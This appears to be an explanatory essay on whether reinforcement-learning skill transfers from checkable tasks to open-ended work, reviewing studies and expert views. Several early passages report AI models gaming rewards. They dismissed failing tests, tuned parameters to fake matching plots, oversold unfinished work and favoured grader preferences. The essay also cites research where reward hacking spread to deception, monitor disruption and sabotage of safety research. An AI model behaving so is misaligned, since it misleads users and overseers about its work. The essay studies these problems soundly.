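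These are one expert's observations, and he chose tasks that make such failures more likely. But other people reported similar experiences in the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. One wrote that Opus 4.6 introduced errors several times a week and then dismissed the failing tests as old failures, almost never checking. Another quoted Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, who found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the mistakes. Readers with bad experiences had more reason to comment, so these reports do not show how common the problem is.

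Greenblatt suspects that reinforcement learning taught the models to appear successful, because the graders in training could not distinguish apparent success from real success on tasks that are hard to check. The parts the models skipped were typically ones where they were more likely to fail and where a program could not easily check the work. They could also have learned to stop early if training penalised long responses or cut them off. He also suggests that the habit could have spread partly from other tasks, and that there was too little good training on hard-to-check work to correct it. But he does not know what rewards Anthropic used, and he says he often cannot tell a learned tendency from a lack of ability.

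Poor grading would produce this result only if it rewarded superficial attempts more than serious ones, as in the earlier example of padded answers. This could happen if a superficial attempt with a confident summary looked finished more often than a serious attempt did. A penalty for length would have a similar effect.

Two experiments show that training can have such effects. One commenter built a word game in which a policy had to link words through common phrases and a reward model graded the results. The policy learned to claim that its phrases were common even when they weren't, and it usually did not mention this trick in its written reasoning. In a larger study that Rogero describes, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, fine-tuned the reasoning model o3 on statements about what users and developers wanted and what the grader preferred. When these conflicted, o3 favoured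 the grader's preferences, and more strongly as training progressed. Both results make Greenblatt's explanation more plausible, but neither experiment involved the Claude models he used.

An employee of an AI company, commenting on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, accepted most of the observations but disputed how worrying they were. The employee argued that the models seem to follow learned habits instead of deliberately deceiving people, and that they generally admit their mistakes when asked. The employee added that worse behaviour people had feared, such as strategically undermining oversight, had not appeared. Greenblatt largely agreed, though he thought that some OpenAI models had reasoned fairly consistently about how to satisfy a grader. This disagreement is mainly about future danger. A habit of overselling is harmful to someone who wants a reward for fuzzy tasks, whether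 or not it is deliberate.

Other replies discussed how to fix the problem. One commenter pointed out that people in large organisations also hide mistakes, because looking competent helps them get hired and promoted, and that an AI system may be easier to change than an organisation. Another suggested waiting for better evidence, since a strategic memo may be almost impossible to judge today but much easier in six months, when its predictions have come true or failed.

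Developers are trying to fix these problems. A commenter noted that in announcing Opus 4.7, Anthropic claimed improvements in many of the behaviours Greenblatt describes. In a risk report, Anthropic also called Mythos Preview its best-aligned released model but acknowledged that it could still take concerning actions to get around obstacles. Greenblatt gives a 70% chance that the problems he saw will shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, and a 45% chance that they will almost disappear. But he thinks similar behaviour is very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and a quick human check doesn't help, which is where an accurate reward is hardest to build.

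### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

A flawed reward can also affect behaviour that it never graded. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025), which Rogero summarises, examined how models behaved elsewhere after learning to reward hack in the kind of training environments Anthropic uses for its real models. Learning to hack drastically increased other misbehaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Because Anthropic controlled the training, the study is much better evidence about causes than reports on finished models, whose training outsiders cannot vary.

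Further training with human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested only casual conversations could have concluded that the problem was gone. Similarly, none of the GPT-4o tests covered the behaviour that changed.

A remedy called inoculation prompting worked better. During training, the researchers explicitly told the model that reward hacking was acceptable. A model that then hacks is doing something it was told it could do, so training does not reinforce a general habit of ignoring what people want. According to Rogero, why this works is still poorly understood. The researchers recommend it only as one safeguard among several, and later research found gaps in the protection.

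Inoculation is also harder to combine with rewards from real users, because a company cannot put an instruction that permits cheating into its customers' conversations. Greenblatt notes that the company would have to add the instruction after the model responds, and that training on responses written without it makes the method less effective. Even when inoculation works, it does not improve the reward. A policy can still learn to hide bugs from the tests without becoming deceptive in other ways.

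## Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks, and what experts expect

Anthropic's experiments showed that a model that learns to cheat on some tasks can also cheat on quite different ones. If skill carried over as easily, developers could keep training on mathematics and code and would have much less need for a reward for essays, advice or software design. Several research groups have looked for such transfer by training a model only on checkable problems and testing it on other work.

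### From mathematics to other questions with right answers

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, on mathematics alone. One version learned through GRPO, with a reward for correct final answers. Another learned by imitating a larger model's solutions to the same problems. Each figure below is an average over four tests:

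| Tests | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, code, planning and health care | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Reading, instructions, false claims and common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where this table has 51.0, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

Imitation damaged the skills in the last row, while reinforcement learning improved them. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast among more than 20 released models. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's word probabilities much less, which may be why it did less damage.

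However, about two-thirds of the gain in the second row came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3 for the same untrained model on that test, so the low starting score probably had more to do with how the model presented its answers than with how well it could plan. The tests in the last row also have right answers, although Huan and colleagues call them "non-reasoning" tasks. None of the twelve tests asks for an essay or for advice to a particular person.

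Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same mathematics problems and added a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which was already an assistant:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
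| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval (recognising false claims) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

On each of the science, planning and tool-use tests, the same training raised one model's score and lowered the other's. Qwen lost about seven points each on planning and tool use, where Huan and colleagues had reported small gains. Whether mathematics training helps with another task seems to depend on the model, the task and the details of the training run.

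To see what had changed, Cheng and colleagues compared 16 solutions from Qwen before training with 16 after it, on each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the untrained model had used three strategies and the trained one used the same strategy all 16 times. In their theory, training shifts the model's preferences among strategies, and the shift carries over to a new task according to how similar that task looks to the model. With two strategies and one training problem, the rule comes to

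new odds = old odds × (change in odds on the training problem)^c

where c measures the similarity. Suppose a model plans essays by arguing towards one conclusion half the time and by comparing several drafts the other half. Mathematics training makes it nine times as likely, in odds, to work towards one conclusion on a mathematics problem. If c is 0.5 for essays, the odds there become √9, or 3 to 1, and the model compares drafts for only a quarter of its essays. Essays that need a single line of argument may get better, and those that need exploration may get worse. The theory explains how one kind of training can both help and harm, but Cheng and colleagues did not test it on writing.

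### From mathematics to open-ended answers

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) report the most direct experiment on open-ended tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base several times with the same algorithm and number of prompts (5,000), but varied the type of prompt and the source of the reward separately. The prompts were mathematics problems, questions from many academic subjects, or ordinary chat requests, and the reward came from either a check against a reference answer or a reward model.

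| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

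Training on mathematics with checked answers improved open-ended conversation. It produced almost half as much gain as chat training on AlpacaEval, and about 70% as much on Arena-Hard. Part of this gain probably came from the model learning to give a complete answer at all, since it could barely hold a conversation at the start. More checkable data did not add much improvement. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

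Transfer from chat to mathematics and code was stronger. Chat training, which did not compare answers with a reference, improved both about as much as training on mathematics did. Better formatting explains little of this gain, because reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%. Both kinds of training may mainly have brought out abilities the model already had. A thousand chat prompts produced most of the gain in mathematics, while the AlpacaEval score was still rising steeply at 5,000 prompts.

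More training on checkable tasks could also undo some of the progress. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat model further on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, though its Arena-Hard score held up.

Language models graded all the open-ended answers, and they may share some of the reward model's preferences. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but ranked the models in the same order, scoring the chat model 21.9 and the mathematics model 8.9 on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, a gap of 14 points remained after correcting for length and formatting. These checks make it unlikely that style alone explains the difference, but no people read the answers. The models were also small and had no room for long reasoning, where training on mathematics might help most.

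In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) studied long reasoning. Their models, trained on chat, beat released models trained on mathematics by 10 to 25 points on average in chat and creative writing. That comparison is loose, because the released models differ in many other ways and some had learned by imitation. In a more informative, controlled experiment, the researchers trained pairs of models on about 7,500 real requests with a reward model, and let only one model in each pair reason before answering. In the six pairs trained with GRPO, reasoning raised the average chat score by 3 to 8 points, and it improved creative writing in five of them. Reasoning before answering is therefore useful beyond mathematics, but models seem to need a reward on open-ended tasks to learn to use it there.

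### Why released models cannot settle it

A commercial model that writes good reports after heavy training on code is ambiguous evidence of transfer, because its maker has probably trained it on fuzzy tasks too, as DeepSeek did with its helpfulness model and OpenAI did with users' ratings. Toner gives the example of Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning on browsing tasks but didn't say how it graded them. The product's success could mean that OpenAI had found a way to grade research at scale, or that skill from mathematics and code carried over, so that a little training on research was enough. Kadam's finding that more capable models write more maintainable code is ambiguous in the same way.

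Failures are easier to interpret, because a model that fails after both kinds of training evidently did not learn enough from either. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on each question. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work.

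The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. They made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. The logs show that the agents used poor judgement and sometimes ignored their instructions.

So the agents managed the part of the work that a program can largely check but failed at deciding what was worth trying, as one would expect if skill carries over only partly. However, two papers are a very small sample, and reviewers who had spent months on a question may have preferred their own approach. Six days of unsupervised work is also hard for reasons unrelated to fuzzy goals. For example, agents can lose track of earlier results.

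### How far ease of checking explains progress

Jason Wei, who helped create o1 at OpenAI, argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will eventually master every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He reasons that reinforcement learning can improve whatever a developer can measure, and that many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A Sudoku, for example, takes many attempts to solve and only a glance to check. But checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it.

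Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to check. Applied to software, they separate working code from maintainable code quite sharply:

| Condition | Does the patch work? | Will it be easy to maintain? |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what is right | Mostly | Often not |
| A check takes seconds | Often, with tests | No, the evidence takes months or years |
| Many answers can go through at once | Yes | Only with a proxy |
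| The check follows real quality closely | Fairly well, if the tests are good | Not with current proxies |
| The check can rank answers | Yes, by the share of tests passed | Only roughly |

Fast progress on a task that nobody can check reliably would count against Wei's rule. The fiction experiment by Motwani and colleagues is a modest example, because a model improved by comparing its own stories, and professional writers preferred the results. The rule is also hard to disprove. A developer can make a task easier to check by preparing answers or tests in advance, so anyone can later credit a success to better checking. A fair test would require rating how checkable various tasks are before training starts.

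A long failure on an easily checked task would also count against the rule, and Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a possible example in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He observes that computer use has improved much more slowly than coding, even though it is easy to check whether an agent using a web browser has ordered the right item. He attributes this to a second requirement, that a task be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run it many times from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that tried the same checkout. Developers can build copies of popular websites, but so far this has taken a lot of labour. Patel also mentions other possible causes, such as a shortage of good visual training data.

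This refines Wei's rule more than it refutes it, since Wei already requires checks that can run on many answers at once. Patel adds that the model must also be able to make many attempts. That requirement rules out much more than web browsing. A court case, an election campaign or a new business happens once and may take years, and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed to see the effect.

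Patel's view would be weakened if models learned quickly from a few attempts that nobody could repeat. Cursor's training on live users is a partial exception, because no simulator can replay those users' situations. But Cursor gets enough reactions, quickly enough, to make up for the lack of repetition. Law firms don't get comparable feedback. Patel also predicts that computer use will improve a great deal once AI can build accurate copies of websites by itself. If AI could do this and progress stayed slow, lack of repetition would not have been the main obstacle.

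### The bet on many environments

According to Patel, the leading AI companies are betting that they don't need a reward for every kind of work. They expect training on millions of verifiable tasks, in thousands of varied environments, to teach models general problem-solving, including how to make progress for weeks on an open-ended task. Such training uses data very inefficiently, but a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. A model that learns well within a session could then learn on the job whatever its training didn't cover.

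The companies are spending on reinforcement learning. Scale AI supplies training data to several of them, and its product head, Chetan Rane, said in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that more than half of its training work was on reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Rane said that some generalisation happens but that there are "fundamental limitations". He also said that companies' models were diverging, with some companies concentrating on coding and others on business or consumer uses. The choice of training tasks would matter less if skill carried over freely. But Scale AI builds training environments, so it benefits if customers believe they need one for every task.

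The bet fails if new environments stop improving performance on tasks outside them. Two of the experiments above count mildly against the bet, though neither can show what thousands of long and varied tasks would do for a much larger model. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's mathematics training, the planning score rose from 66.1 to 72.1 and the science score from 47.3 to 49.7, but instruction following fell from 59.6 to 56.7 and tool use from 22.7 to 20.6. When Yin and colleagues moved from mathematics to many subjects, the AlpacaEval score rose by only five points.

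Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen 1,024 attempts at each problem. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, mathematics training doubled the success rate of single attempts but reduced the share of problems solved at least once from 90% to 83%. The same training raised that share from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a puzzle the untrained model rarely solved. Training can make rare successes more common on a task it never covered, but it can also stop the model from using approaches that a few problems needed.

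Patel doubts that the bet will fully succeed. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel argues that if skill does not carry over from short tasks to long ones, it is unlikely to carry over from office work to founding a company. He concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark, which was about the length of the text, not the kind of task. Sutskever's complaint that models generalise much worse than people also supports Patel's doubt.

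Toner's best guess in 2025 lay between the optimists' and the sceptics' views. She expected developers to find automatic checks for some more areas, but only for a small part of what people want from AI. She thought skill would then carry over well enough that hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples would be enough for excellent performance in many other areas. She did not know how broad each area would be. One set of examples might cover everything a personal assistant does, or booking flights and scheduling meetings might each need a separate set.

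So far the evidence is compatible with Toner's guess. When Yin and colleagues trained their mathematics model further on 5,000 chat prompts, its Arena-Hard score rose from 64.2 to 80.3, slightly above that of the model trained on chat alone. However, this training also relied on a reward model that had already learned from a large collection of human preferences. For legal advice or software design, somebody would have to collect similar preferences from experts. If models trained on mathematics and code still performed poorly after a few thousand good examples of that kind, Toner's guess would be wrong. Rane's account of diverging models suggests that the areas may be narrow.

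### Judging the work afterwards

Will Brown leads applied research at Prime Intellect, which provides tools for reinforcement learning. In a talk, *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026), he argued that developers can make rewards for messy tasks because mistakes are easier to see afterwards than to predict. For example, a developer would find it hard to specify in advance how an agent should handle every refund, but a model that judges the finished conversation can identify where the agent went wrong. The developer can have several models review the same conversation, keep the criticisms they agree on, and turn these into a rubric for a cheaper judge.

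Brown also recommends working backwards from a finished result. A developer can take a completed change to a software project, remove part of it, and train an agent to restore the missing part. This guarantees that a solution exists but, like a single reference patch, doesn't show whether another solution would be better.

Brown's case would be much weaker if judges that saw the whole record graded no better than judges that didn't, or if experts disliked the work of policies trained on the resulting rubrics. The evidence is mixed. Yao, Zeng and colleagues improved a coding agent with rubrics drawn from earlier runs, but those rubrics depended on verified test results. Greenblatt saw reviewing models accept an agent's flattering account of its own work. Brown accepts that some reward hacks appear only once training begins, so he advises short trial runs and leaves the most important judgements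 to people. The gains he reports are on tool-use benchmarks, where a program can usually check the outcome, so they do not test his argument on the hard-to-check tasks that most need it.

Hindsight can also come too late to be useful for training. In another 2026 essay, on how people recognise scientific progress, Patel argues that this is normal for large new ideas in science. When Copernicus put the sun at the centre in 1543, his model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's, so a grader that rewarded accuracy would have rejected it. Heliocentrism also implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves, but nobody measured that shift until 1838. A rule of thumb, such as explaining an oddity in a planet's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, would not have worked as a reward either. That approach led astronomers to Neptune when they applied it to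 Uranus, but it failed for Mercury, where the real explanation was general relativity.

A grader could prove Patel wrong if, using only the evidence available at the time, it gave higher rankings to theories that later succeeded than to their rivals. His claim concerns ideas whose worth takes decades to show, so quick successes, such as a new proof or a confirmed experiment, don't count against it, and nothing that has happened since he wrote could have refuted it.

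Patel grants that scientists have often chosen well long before the decisive test, using judgement that nobody can yet put into words. A designer doesn't have to state the rules for a reward model, so it might learn some of that judgement from past cases. But there are few cases this large, and the modern text used to train language models already records how each one ended.
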